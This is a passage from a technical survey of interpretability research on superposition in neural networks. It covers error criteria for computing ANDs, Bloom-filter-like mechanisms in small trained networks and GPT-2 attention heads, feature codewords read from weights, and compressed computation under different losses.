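The two requirements differ because the pairs share their readings. With 20 active features out of 100,000, about 2 million pairs have exactly one active member. These pairs are the most likely to cause false alarms, but their scores come from only 100,000 single-feature readings. The largest noise is about λ₁ = 2.45 standard deviations among the active features and about λ₀ = 4.80 among the inactive ones, so the noise in any pair with one active member is at most about their sum, 7.25. The midpoint bias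 leaves a margin of 0.5, so every output is right if 7.25 × √(k/d) is below 0.5. With k = 20, this requires d above about 4,200.

The expected number of errors is a sum over pairs, and it ignores that pairs share readings. It would be the same if all 2 million pairs had independent noise. The largest total would then be about 7.62 standard deviations of a single reading, and the required width would rise to 4,640. The noise of the two readings is contained in a disc when the pairs are independent, and in a rectangle with half-sides λ₁ and λ₀ when they share readings. These shapes are the "two geometries" of the title.

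Sharing also makes errors occur together. If one active feature has a very high reading, it can push its scores with many inactive features above the threshold at once. Such inputs are rare, but each adds many errors to the average. In one setting with the midpoint bias and 1,024 active features, about 96% of simulated draws had no errors, yet the expected number of errors was 2.26. Draws with any errors therefore had about 50 errors on average.

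The best bias θ is above 1.5 because the largest noise is greater among the 2 million pairs with one active member than among the 190 pairs with two. Pairs with one active member must score below θ despite noise of up to 7.25 standard deviations, which requires 7.25 × √(k/d) < θ − 1. For pairs with two, the largest noise is 2λ₁ = 4.90 standard deviations, which requires 4.90 × √(k/d) < 2 − θ. Adding the two conditions gives 12.14 × √(k/d) < 1, which requires a width of about 2,950, with θ at about 1.60.

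When ln k is negligible compared with ln m, the four widths differ by up to a factor of eight, from 2k ln m to 16k ln m. For k = 20 and m = 100,000, they differ by only a factor of 1.6, because ln k (3.0) is not negligible compared with ln m (11.5). The limiting formulas are therefore misleading at this size. For the last row of the table, 2k ln m gives about 460 dimensions instead of 2,950.

The four formulas give roughly the width at which a layer goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, so none of these widths is large enough to be safe. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, with a nearly optimal bias. At the width marking the centre of the transition, corrected for finite size, all outputs were right in only 15% of draws. This rose to 83% at 1.2 times that width and 99.8% at 1.5 times. The transition is more gradual when fewer features are active.

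### Single features, later layers and other content

In the same model, reading every stored feature correctly takes a width of k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,050 in the example. Reading the AND of every pair takes 2.8 times that width. This modest increase is consistent with the parameter bound, because the 5 billion threshold units, each with its own weights, already specify all the pairs.

If a later layer needs the ANDs, the network also has to store them. Twenty active features produce 190 active ANDs, so many more outputs than inputs are active at once. Li and colleagues give a formula for storing the ANDs along new random directions and reading them back. For all 5 billion ANDs, the expected number of errors when storing and reading them back vanishes only at a width of about 18,700, compared with 3,130 for computing them from the inputs.

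Other content in the vector increases the required width further. If the 20 active features share the vector with 60 active features from an independent random dictionary, the interference variance is four times as large, and all four widths in the table quadruple. Anyone studying one family of features in a residual stream should therefore estimate how much else is active there.

The widths also depend on storing the features as a weighted sum of random directions. With an unrestricted encoding, 2k numbers are enough. Li and colleagues number the features from 1 to m and represent the active set by the coefficients of the polynomial

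P(y) = (y − a₁)²(y − a₂)² … (y − aₖ)²

where a₁ to aₖ are the numbers of the active features. P(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 otherwise, so features i and j are both active exactly when P(i) + P(j) is below 1/2. A threshold unit can check this, because P(i) + P(j) is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant. For 20 active features, the code has only 40 numbers, but with m = 100,000 some of them can approach 10²⁰⁰, and the smallest rounding error would ruin the result. A narrow layer that computes many ANDs is therefore not enough to show that a network uses overlapping feature directions.

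### Stating the error criterion

The average fraction of wrong outputs is the most common score for a layer and the easiest to do well on. Li and colleagues prove that with a fixed bias this fraction goes to zero whenever d/k goes to infinity, however many features there are. Nearly all pairs of features have no active member, so their ANDs are easy to get right. In the simulation at the centre of the transition, 85% of draws had at least one wrong output, although the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²².

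The strictest requirement is that every output be right on every possible input, including inputs chosen to exploit the overlaps between directions. With the midpoint bias, this takes a width of order k² log m when m is much larger than k. That is close to the quadratic growth that Garg and colleagues proved for reading single features.

A report that a layer computes certain features in superposition should therefore state what kind of error was measured. The relevant figure is the share of inputs on which every output is right if a single false alarm would spoil the result, or the expected number of errors if each error does separate harm. A sample average can badly underestimate the expected number, because the inputs that contribute most to it may be too rare to appear in the test. In the most extreme simulation, with 1,024⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 draws had no errors, but the exact calculation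 gave an expected count of about 3 × 10¹⁹.

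## Recognising a Bloom filter in a trained network

Some layers are exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. A Bloom filter makes errors of this kind, and at least one small network has learned something very similar to a Bloom filter by gradient descent.

### How a Bloom filter works and how often it fails

A Bloom filter stores a set in an array of w bits, all 0 at first. Hash functions give each item a codeword of h more or less random positions, and adding the item to the set switches on the bits at those positions. The array for a set is therefore the union of its members' codewords. An item passes the membership test if all h of its positions are on, so a non-member passes only if the union covers its codeword.

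Storing k items involves hk random choices of position. Each choice misses a given position with probability 1 − 1/w, so the position is still off at the end with probability (1 − 1/w)^(hk), or about e^(−hk/w). A false positive requires h positions that are all on, which has a probability of about

(1 − e^(−hk/w))^h

A larger h gives a non-member more chances to hit a position that is off, but also fills the array faster. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) shows that the best choice is h = (w/k) ln 2, which leaves about half the array on.

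With w = 128 and k = 5, the best h is 18. Each non-member then passes with probability about 4.6 in a million, so we expect about 0.05 false positives among 10,000 items. If we store 10 items in the same array, we expect about 60, so doubling the number of stored items increases the errors more than a thousandfold. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) reports a similarly abrupt change in experiments with sparse binary vectors, where bundling either failed or worked almost perfectly depending on the number of dimensions.

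The formula slightly underestimates the false-positive rate because it treats the h positions as independent, whereas an unusually full array makes all of them more likely to be on. *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters* (Bose, Guo and colleagues, 2004) proves that the true rate is always higher when h is at least 2, although the difference is negligible for large arrays and small h. For this small array, if every item has exactly 18 different positions, I get about 0.05 false positives for 5 stored items, as before, but nearly 100 for 10.

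A Bloom filter with the best h needs about 1.44 k log₂(m/δ) positions to keep the expected number of false positives among m items below δ. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that any method without false negatives needs at least k log₂(m/δ) bits when members are rare, so a Bloom filter is fairly close to optimal. The required width grows like k log m, as it does for a linear readout that has to work on a typical input.

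### The link to vector-symbolic architectures

*Autoscaling Bloom Filter* (Kleyko, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) describes the Bloom filter in terms of hyperdimensional computing. Each codeword is a vector with h ones and w − h zeros. Bundling these vectors counts how many members use each position, and capping the counts at 1 gives the standard filter, as in the section on capacity. An item passes the membership test if the inner product of its codeword and the filter equals h.

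This view suggests a variant that tolerates some misses. It switches on only the positions that more than a certain number of members use, and accepts items whose inner product is somewhat below h. In an example with 10,000 positions, 500 stored items and h = 100, the standard filter wrongly accepted 52% of non-members. Keeping only the positions used by at least 5 members reduced this to 4% but missed 2% of members. A trained network could learn such a variant, so a few misses would not rule out a Bloom-like mechanism.

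### A Bloom filter built by hand

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 LessWrong post, studies a small network that has to report which tokens are in its input. The input is a weighted sum of the vectors for k tokens, with the tokens chosen at random from a large vocabulary and the weights random and positive. This vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. The network has to assign probability 1/k to each of the k tokens and zero to the rest. It has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose output is added to the input vector. A final matrix turns the result into one score per token, and softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^score.

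The author first solves the task with hand-built weights. Each token's vector is a random codeword, so the input is positive at exactly the positions in the union. The values at these positions differ because the tokens have different weights and some codewords overlap. The hidden layer removes these differences. Each neuron has a negative bias, so it outputs only the excess above a fixed level, which the network then subtracts.

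For example, suppose token A has weight 1.5 and positions 1, 2 and 3, token B has weight 1 and positions 3, 4 and 5, and the fixed level is 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Excess above 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After clamping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final matrix scores each token by adding up the clamped values at its positions. A and B both score 3, whereas without clamping they would have scored 5.5 and 4.5. A token with positions 1, 5 and 6 scores 2, and multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes its probability negligible. But a token with positions 2, 4 and 5 also scores 3, so the network would give it the same probability as A and B, which is the same kind of false positive that a Bloom filter produces.

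After clamping, the vector for A and B together is no longer the sum of their separate vectors, because position 3 counts only once. The linear model of activations therefore holds before the hidden layer but not after it.

### Evidence from the trained network

The author then trained a network of this kind from scratch. Its weights, activations and errors are better evidence of a Bloom filter than nearly uniform output probabilities, which other solutions to the task could also produce. The post cites earlier work showing that, even with a random Gaussian output matrix, there is usually a vector that gives a small set of tokens equal scores above all the others, although the author doubts that a network could learn to compute it.

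The input weights, which connect tokens to hidden neurons, fall into two separate clusters. Treating the upper cluster as "on" gives each token a binary codeword with no visible pattern. The output weights, which connect hidden neurons back to tokens, also form two clusters. Once rows and columns are exchanged, the negative output weights match the positive input weights exactly in position, but not in size. The hand-built network has the same on/off pattern, because a neuron that removes the excess at a position has to lower the scores of the tokens that use that position.

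The activations show the clamping. Values at positions in the union vary widely before the hidden layer, forming groups that seem to correspond to how many codewords overlap at each position, but lie in a fairly narrow range after it. On every input the author tried, the low values before the hidden layer were exactly those at positions outside the union.

The errors are the most specific evidence. On most random sets, nearly all the probability went to the correct tokens. A small, separate group of sets had a noticeably lower total, and in the example the post examines, one extra token received about the same probability as the correct ones. The union of the correct tokens' codewords completely covered that token's codeword. With k correct tokens and one such false positive, the correct tokens' share of the probability falls to about k/(k + 1), or 83% for k = 5. Tokens with just one uncovered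 position received much smaller probabilities, all similar to one another. There is no reason to expect ordinary interference to produce such distinct levels.

In one batch of random sets, the union covered the whole codeword of every token whose probability was above a chosen cut-off. The case would be stronger with the reverse check, which is to use the weights to list every covered token in advance and then confirm that the network gives each one a full share.

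The author calls the post's explanation incomplete. Its estimates of the correct tokens' scores vary too much to explain why those tokens get such uniform probabilities. But the gap between a full match and a match with one position missing is large enough to explain why near misses rarely become false positives. The author also says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters. The training sets were uniformly random, unlike the words in real text, so even the random-looking codewords may be specific to this task.

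### Why overlap between active tokens helps

Overlap between active features usually causes error in a linear readout, but in a Bloom filter it lowers the risk of false positives. Active tokens with overlapping codewords switch on fewer positions, so a non-member is less likely to pass.

In the example with 128 positions, five tokens have 90 positions between them, counting repeats. If their codewords don't overlap, they cover 90 different positions, and we expect about 10 false positives among 10,000 tokens. Random codewords typically cover about 68 positions, which reduces the expected number to 0.03. With 60 positions it is about 0.002. Consistent with this, the tokens in the post's example of a failure covered an unusually large number of positions, and several other tokens were nearly false positives on the same input.

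Codewords shouldn't all overlap heavily, because two tokens with nearly the same codeword would be hard to tell apart whenever only one of them was active. But if certain tokens often occur together, giving them some positions in common would keep the union small on the inputs that matter most. Training the same network on realistic combinations of tokens could test whether it learns to do this.

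### Rare discrete errors and constant small ones

Suppose we store the same five tokens along random directions in 128 dimensions and read them with inner products. Nearly every readout is slightly wrong on every input, with a typical error of √(5/128), or about 0.2. Halving the mean squared error requires doubling the width. In the Bloom filter, most inputs produce no error, and halving the expected number of false positives takes only about 7 more positions.

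The post presents this difference in scaling as a major advantage of the Bloom filter. I think part of the difference comes from comparing a thresholded output with an unthresholded one. If we apply a threshold to the linear readout, its probability of error also falls exponentially with width. The Bloom filter still does better in this example. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the linear readout gives about one wrong token per input under a Gaussian approximation, compared with 0.05 for the filter.

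Clamping has the drawback of discarding the tokens' strengths. This may matter less than it seems, because a network can compute adjustments to the probabilities separately. When the author trained a network to give the tokens unequal probabilities, its hidden layer came out the same.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect rare, confident errors. It models the recall of arbitrary facts as a membership test in which a system with limited memory has to assign a confidence to every plausible statement. Under log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and in the limit where facts are a tiny share of all statements, the best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence and gives each non-fact either zero or the same confidence as a fact. Small transformers trained on random strings tended to do this, as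 did pretrained language models fine-tuned on book identification numbers. The theorem concerns facts stored in a model's weights, so it supports the Bloom filter account of activations only by analogy.

A histogram of the error per input is a better way to spot a Bloom filter than the average error, which can hide rare errors. A Bloom filter produces a large group of inputs with error near zero and a small group with error well away from zero.

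### Membership testing in language models

The closest report from real language models concerns attention heads that detect whether the current token has appeared earlier in the text. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, identifies three such heads in GPT-2 small and similar ones in two larger GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, all three reliably attended to the earlier copy of a repeated token. Balogh then measured how often they responded to new tokens as the number of different earlier tokens grew, with the text length fixed at 200 tokens:

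| Different earlier tokens | Head L1H11 | Head L0H1 | Head L0H5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

The false-positive formula fits L1H11 almost perfectly, with an array of about 5 bits. But the fit has two adjustable parameters, and three of its five data points are at 100%, so a close match was easy to get. The fit also gives 0.86 hash functions per token, which no actual Bloom filter could have. The other two heads make far fewer errors than a Bloom filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension a head uses to compare tokens. This is not very surprising, because an attention head compares the current token with each earlier token separately and doesn't have to merge the earlier tokens into one array.

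The GPT-2 heads' errors also differ from those of a standard Bloom filter, which is no more likely to confuse similar items than unrelated ones. The heads responded more often to tokens whose embeddings were similar to an earlier token's. L0H5, for example, had a false-positive rate of 37% at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and 0% at 0.5. Balogh compares this to distance-sensitive Bloom filters, which test whether an item is close to a member of the set. An ordinary similarity comparison would also produce this pattern.

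A fourth head shows that a good fit can mislead. Its errors initially matched the Bloom formula with an R² of 0.99, but in that experiment texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. When text length was held fixed, the head responded to new tokens 100% of the time, however few distinct tokens came before, as the control heads did. Balogh therefore withdrew it from the list.

Balogh describes the evidence as behavioural and did not analyse the heads' weights. Replacing the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one, so these heads do more than detect repetition. The results are good evidence that GPT-2 tests for repeated tokens, but they don't show that it uses a Bloom filter. Showing that would require finding codewords in the weights and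 errors that depend on whether a union covers those codewords, as in the small network.

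## Reading feature codes from a network's weights

An interpreter can look for codewords directly in a network's weights, without training a second network such as an SAE. In Adler and Shavit's hand-built network, the two inputs of an AND meet on a shared set of neurons, called an output channel, which suggests what to look for. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh investigate whether gradient descent finds similar channels. They call this way of computing "feature channel coding".

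### Inputs that share neurons

In their hand-built example, a layer computes x₃ AND x₆. Both inputs have weight 1 to neurons 4 and 10 and weight 0 to every other neuron. With a bias of −1, each of the two neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The codeword for "x₃ AND x₆" is therefore {4, 10}. The two inputs of an AND have the same set of neurons here, so their columns in the weight matrix match, whereas in the universal AND construction every input has its own random set.

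Adler, Alistarh and Shavit then trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula that joins eight ANDs with ORs. Each input belonged to exactly one AND. The raw weights seemed to have no pattern, but when the researchers kept only the neurons with positive output weights and placed the columns for each AND's two inputs side by side, the two columns were almost identical. The codeword for "x₃ AND x₁₁" was {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, and the one for "x₉ AND x₁₃" was {0, 6, 8, 14}.

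Codewords overlap, so the activation of a single neuron doesn't identify which AND is true. Neuron 4 belongs to four codewords and responds when x₃ and x₄ are on together, although they are not partners. But x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4, while the partners x₃ and x₁₁ share six, so x₃ and x₄ produce a weaker signal. Neurons with negative output weights weaken it further. Partners tend to have weights of opposite sign to these neurons, which cancel when both partners are on. x₃ and x₄ both have positive weights to one such neuron, so together they activate it and it subtracts from the output.

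### Extracting a formula

A small made-up network shows how to recover a formula from weights like these. It has four hidden neurons and computes (x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄). An output above 1.25 means "true", and this rule gives the correct result for all 16 possible inputs.

| Neuron | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ | Bias | Output weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
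| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

1. Find the partners. Take the absolute value of every input weight and correlate the columns with each other. The columns for x₃ and x₆ are then identical, as are those for x₂ and x₄, while any other two columns have a correlation of −0.33. Without the absolute values, the correlation between partners would be only 0.40, because they have opposite signs in neuron 4.
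2. Split the neurons by the sign of their output weight. Neurons 1 to 3 give evidence that the formula is true, and neuron 4 gives evidence against it.
3. Read off the codewords. Among neurons 1 to 3, those with positive weights from both partners form the codeword, which is {1, 3} for x₃ and x₆ and {2, 3} for x₂ and x₄.
4. Check the biases. A clearly negative bias means that one input alone has little effect, so the neuron computes an AND. For an OR, the bias should be close to zero. In the trained networks, it averaged −0.61 for ANDs and 0.008 for ORs.

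Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested the first step on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. This step almost always recovered the whole formula when the network was trained on enough data to learn it well. With too little data, both the network and the extraction made mistakes, as we would expect if the extraction reads what the network has learned.

The weights may also contain a different formula from the one that generated the training labels. When the labels came from a formula like (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂) AND …, the network detected pairs with both inputs off and output "false" if there were any. This rule is logically equivalent, but an interpreter who looked only for ORs in the hidden layer would have missed it.

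The correlation step relies on every AND having exactly two inputs. For longer clauses, the researchers already knew the formula and counted how often the expected sign patterns appeared in the weights. Those experiments test whether the codes exist, but don't show that an interpreter could find unknown features this way.

### Codes compared with chance

The larger experiments used networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and clauses of four inputs each. A neuron counts towards a clause's codeword if its output weight is positive and all four of the clause's inputs have positive weights to it. With 64 neurons and 4 clauses, each clause had about 14 such neurons. If the signs of the weights were random and balanced, only about 2 neurons per clause would qualify (1 in 16 of the roughly 32 with positive output weights).

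Codeword length exceeds chance by less as the formula grows. With 64 clauses, codewords were about twice as long as in random matrices for the smallest networks and 1.7 times as long for networks with 128 neurons. Combinations of three positive weights and one negative weight were rarer than chance in networks with few clauses but became slightly more common than chance as the number of clauses grew. The researchers think the network substitutes these combinations when it doesn't have enough room for complete codewords.

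The codes form early in training. In networks with 32 neurons and 4 clauses, the number of all-positive patterns rose sharply during the first pass through the data and stopped rising after the second, when the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only when the neurons with negative output weights switched to a better pattern, with three negative weights and one positive. For example, a neuron with weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1 outputs zero when all four inputs are on, but responds if the input with weight 2 is on and any of the others is off. Someone who read only the positive codewords would have thought the network had finished learning long before the error disappeared.

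### Where accuracy collapses

For all three network sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. The proposed explanation is that the neurons run out of room to encode the clauses. About half of the d neurons have positive output weights, and each of these has positive weights from about 16 of the 32 inputs, which is enough for 4 clauses of 4 inputs. The network therefore has room for about 2d clause patterns, or 2d/q for each of q clauses. When q = d, the estimate is 2 patterns per clause at any network size. The network with 32 neurons and 32 clauses averaged almost exactly 2, and errors became common when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2.

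The agreement is striking, but 2d/q isn't a strict upper limit, because one positive weight can serve every clause that contains its input. Random signs would give d/32 patterns per clause, which equals 2d/q at 64 clauses and exceeds it beyond that. The threshold is also where a network with one neuron per clause would run out of neurons, so its location alone isn't evidence for codes over that simpler explanation. Better evidence for codes is that errors rose along with the number of clauses that had no codeword.

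These networks therefore learned overlapping codes without computing more features than they had neurons, as Adler, Alistarh and Shavit note. The networks could handle many more clauses when each clause had two inputs. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), also from Shavit's laboratory, reports that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons reduced interference and improved accuracy when features competed for neurons.

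### From codewords to activations

A codeword read from the weights can also be used to decode activations. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons to report whether a string of bits contains four ones in a row. For each of the 125 possible positions, they defined the codeword as the neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights from the four inputs at that position. Codewords had 12.8 neurons on average, and two codewords shared an average of 2.4. Only 70 of the hidden neurons belonged to any codeword, and all 70 had a negative bias.

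Their decoder reported a run of four ones at a position if every neuron in that position's codeword was active enough. It found exactly the right set of positions for 83% of inputs, even though the network had learned only to detect whether such a run existed. On that yes-or-no task, the decoder wrongly reported a run in 6.8% of inputs without one and missed 7.7% of inputs with one. The network's error rates were 0.7% and 1.7%. The codewords thus capture most of the computation. The decoder ignores neurons with negative output weights, which may explain part of the gap in error rates.

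### Beyond one hidden layer

An embedding before the hidden layer can hide the code in that layer's weights, but multiplying the two weight matrices recovers it. If C₀ is the embedding matrix and W₁ the hidden layer's weights, the hidden neurons receive W₁C₀x for an input x, so W₁C₀ contains the weights from the original inputs to the hidden neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks with two kinds of mixing embedding. In both, W₁ looked random, but the codewords were visible in the product.

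Several outputs can also share one hidden layer. With 32 neurons and two outputs of 8 clauses each, the network got both outputs right on 97.3% of test inputs. Most neurons had a large positive weight to only one output and carried codewords for that output's clauses, so an interpreter has to sort the neurons by output before looking for codes. With three outputs, accuracy was 95.1%. With four, there were as many clauses as neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third.

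A second hidden layer is much harder to read because its inputs are the first layer's codewords after a bias and a ReLU. The researchers propose treating its weight matrix W₂ as a product C₂D₂, in which D₂ decodes the first layer's features and C₂ assigns them to new codewords. Isolating C₂ requires knowing what each first-layer feature looks like in the activations, and they have no general method for working this out from the weights. They suggest using an SAE's dictionary instead, but that requires training a second network. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also relies on an SAE to study the language model Gemma-2-9B, and reads each feature's role from the model's weights without using any text.

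Another option is to train the network so that its weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which nearly all weights are zero. The parts needed for a given task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss, and many neurons matched simple concepts such as the nesting depth of a list. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later interprets single weights in such models without choosing a task first. Training for sparsity does not help with reading the ordinary models already in use.

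### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

The formula networks had no more clauses than neurons, so they don't show whether training ever finds a code that computes more functions than there are neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to contain an example, a network built to test a method that splits a network's weights into components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. The network receives 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each, but it has only 50 hidden ReLU neurons. The inputs enter a vector of 1,000 entries along fixed random directions. The hidden layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the answers are then read out along the same directions. The vector already contains the xᵢ part, so the hidden layer only has to supply the ReLUs.

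A network without superposition could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and output zero for the rest. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, and zero is then the correct output. When it is positive, the squared error averages 1/3. The error for active inputs therefore averages 1/6 for the ignored ones and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100. The trained network had a lower error than this naive solution when inputs were sparse, so it appeared to compute all 100 functions in superposition.

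Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so each readout includes interference, which the hidden layer has to correct as well. Its actual target is

ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M is the difference between the identity matrix and the table of overlaps between the directions. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03.

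Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain hidden layer on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the advantage for sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with mixing also returned to the naive loss as soon as they fine-tuned it on labels without mixing, so mixing did more than help training find a better solution. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

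Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single training runs without error bars, but a short calculation supports the central result. Suppose one input is active with a positive value v. The network's 100 outputs are then v times a fixed list of numbers. The lists for all 100 inputs form a 100 × 100 table, which should be the identity matrix. But the network computes every list from the same 50 neurons, so the table has a rank of at most 50. Any such table differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is the error of the naive solution. So no network of this shape can have a lower mean squared error than the naive solution on inputs with one active feature.

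With mixing, the table should equal the identity plus M. This matrix is larger in some directions than in others, so a network that keeps the 50 largest directions loses less than half of the total. The trained weights preserved roughly the top 50 directions and shrank the others. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from a factorisation of M. It also beat the naive loss, but by less than the trained network did, so they don't claim to have the full mechanism.

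The original comparison was wrong because the baseline of 0.083 is for the task without mixing, while the network had learned the task with mixing. The network's low loss did not come from computing more ReLUs than it had neurons.

### A code that appears with fourth-power loss

The same calculation suggests changing the loss. With squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of size 0.1. With fourth-power error, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so ignoring half of the features is penalized much more heavily relative to making many small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network with each loss, using an average of two active inputs.

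The network again learned half of the ReLUs and ignored the others when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with fourth-power error. The standard deviation of the error across features was 100% of the mean under squared error and 3 to 5% for every tested exponent from 2.5 to 8. Borobia and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in the leverage of their trained codes.

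The weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. The neurons with large weights from an input form its codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The Bloom-filter network from the previous section also has two-valued input weights, but it doesn't have to return a value for each feature.

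To test whether codewords identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated feature i and moved the values on its codeword's neurons to the neurons of feature j's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, feature j then had the largest output. Which output is largest therefore depends on which neurons are active, and the small differences between their activations don't change it. The test is fairly easy to pass, because only one feature is active at a time and only the largest output counts.

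A stricter test discards most of the trained weights and measures how much performance remains. The researchers kept only the list of which neurons belong to each codeword. They gave all the large weights one value and all the small weights another, and used a pseudoinverse multiplied by a third number as the decoder. They also tried this with codewords unrelated to the trained network.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
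| --- | --- |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| The same, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Every neuron in equally many codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | About 28 |
| Random network | About 56 |

Three numbers and a rule for choosing codewords thus reproduce nearly all of the network's performance. This is much better evidence for a code than the low loss alone, because it shows which properties of the weights matter. Codewords should overlap little and use all the neurons equally, but their exact composition doesn't matter, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to give a feature the same codeword.

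The network's outputs are systematically too small. When one feature is active with a positive value v, its output is about 0.81v. With 100 features and 50 neurons, an unscaled pseudoinverse would return about half of v, since the average leverage is 0.5. Scaling the decoder up brings the correct output closer to v but also amplifies the false signals on the 99 other outputs, so the best compromise leaves the correct output below v.

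By the earlier calculation, the fourth-power network can't have a lower total squared error than the naive solution when one feature is active. Its reported error for each feature is far lower, but that error is measured only when the feature is positive, so it leaves out most of the false signals. The network makes many small errors instead of a few large ones, so it counts as computing 100 ReLUs only if later layers can tolerate a little noise on every output.

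Weights within codewords vary, and making them uniform increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but the rest is unexplained. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons and found similarly even errors, but did not check its weights for codewords.

### Trained networks that depart from the design

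Two-valued weights are not enough to show that a network uses short codewords. The network in *Compressed Computation* had to compute the ANDs of all pairs among 100 inputs, and its weights also took two values. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, so every neuron responded to every input. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which of the two weights each input has. The readout adds the groups in which the weights match and subtracts the groups in which they differ. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the average activations in the groups are:

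| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Matching minus differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the last column by 4 gives the AND. A researcher who looked only at the neurons with positive weights from both inputs would find part of this mechanism but miss the groups of neurons that cancel the response to a single input.

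A network can also solve a task perfectly with very few neurons and no code. One example task is to recognise eight athletes by first and last name and reject wrong combinations such as "Peyton Ruth". A hand-built solution to this task does use a code, feature channel coding, with six neurons. Each athlete's first and last names connect with weight 1 to the same three neurons, and each neuron has a bias of −1. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while a wrong combination activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Because the codewords are binary numbers, 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

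A trained network with six neurons followed this design only in part. A couple of its neurons voted for correct names in the expected way. Others worked in pairs that voted against wrong combinations, using a method the designers had not anticipated. In its pure form, this method gives each first name a different number and the matching last name its negative:

| Name | Sum | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Verdict |
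| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babe (1) Ruth (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| Peyton (2) Manning (−2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| Peyton (2) Ruth (−1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Babe (1) Manning (−2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |

Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a name. Networks with two neurons also learned this solution, though training sometimes needed help. But the two neurons only detect a mismatch. Both are zero for every correct name, so a later layer could not use them to look up the athlete's sport.

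The extraction procedure from the start of this section fails on these two neurons. All first names have the same pattern of signs, and each column has two equal absolute values, so there is nothing to correlate. Finding the pairs requires looking at the sizes of the weights as well as their signs, but is then easy because the columns of matching names add up to zero.

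## Testing whether a network corrects its own errors

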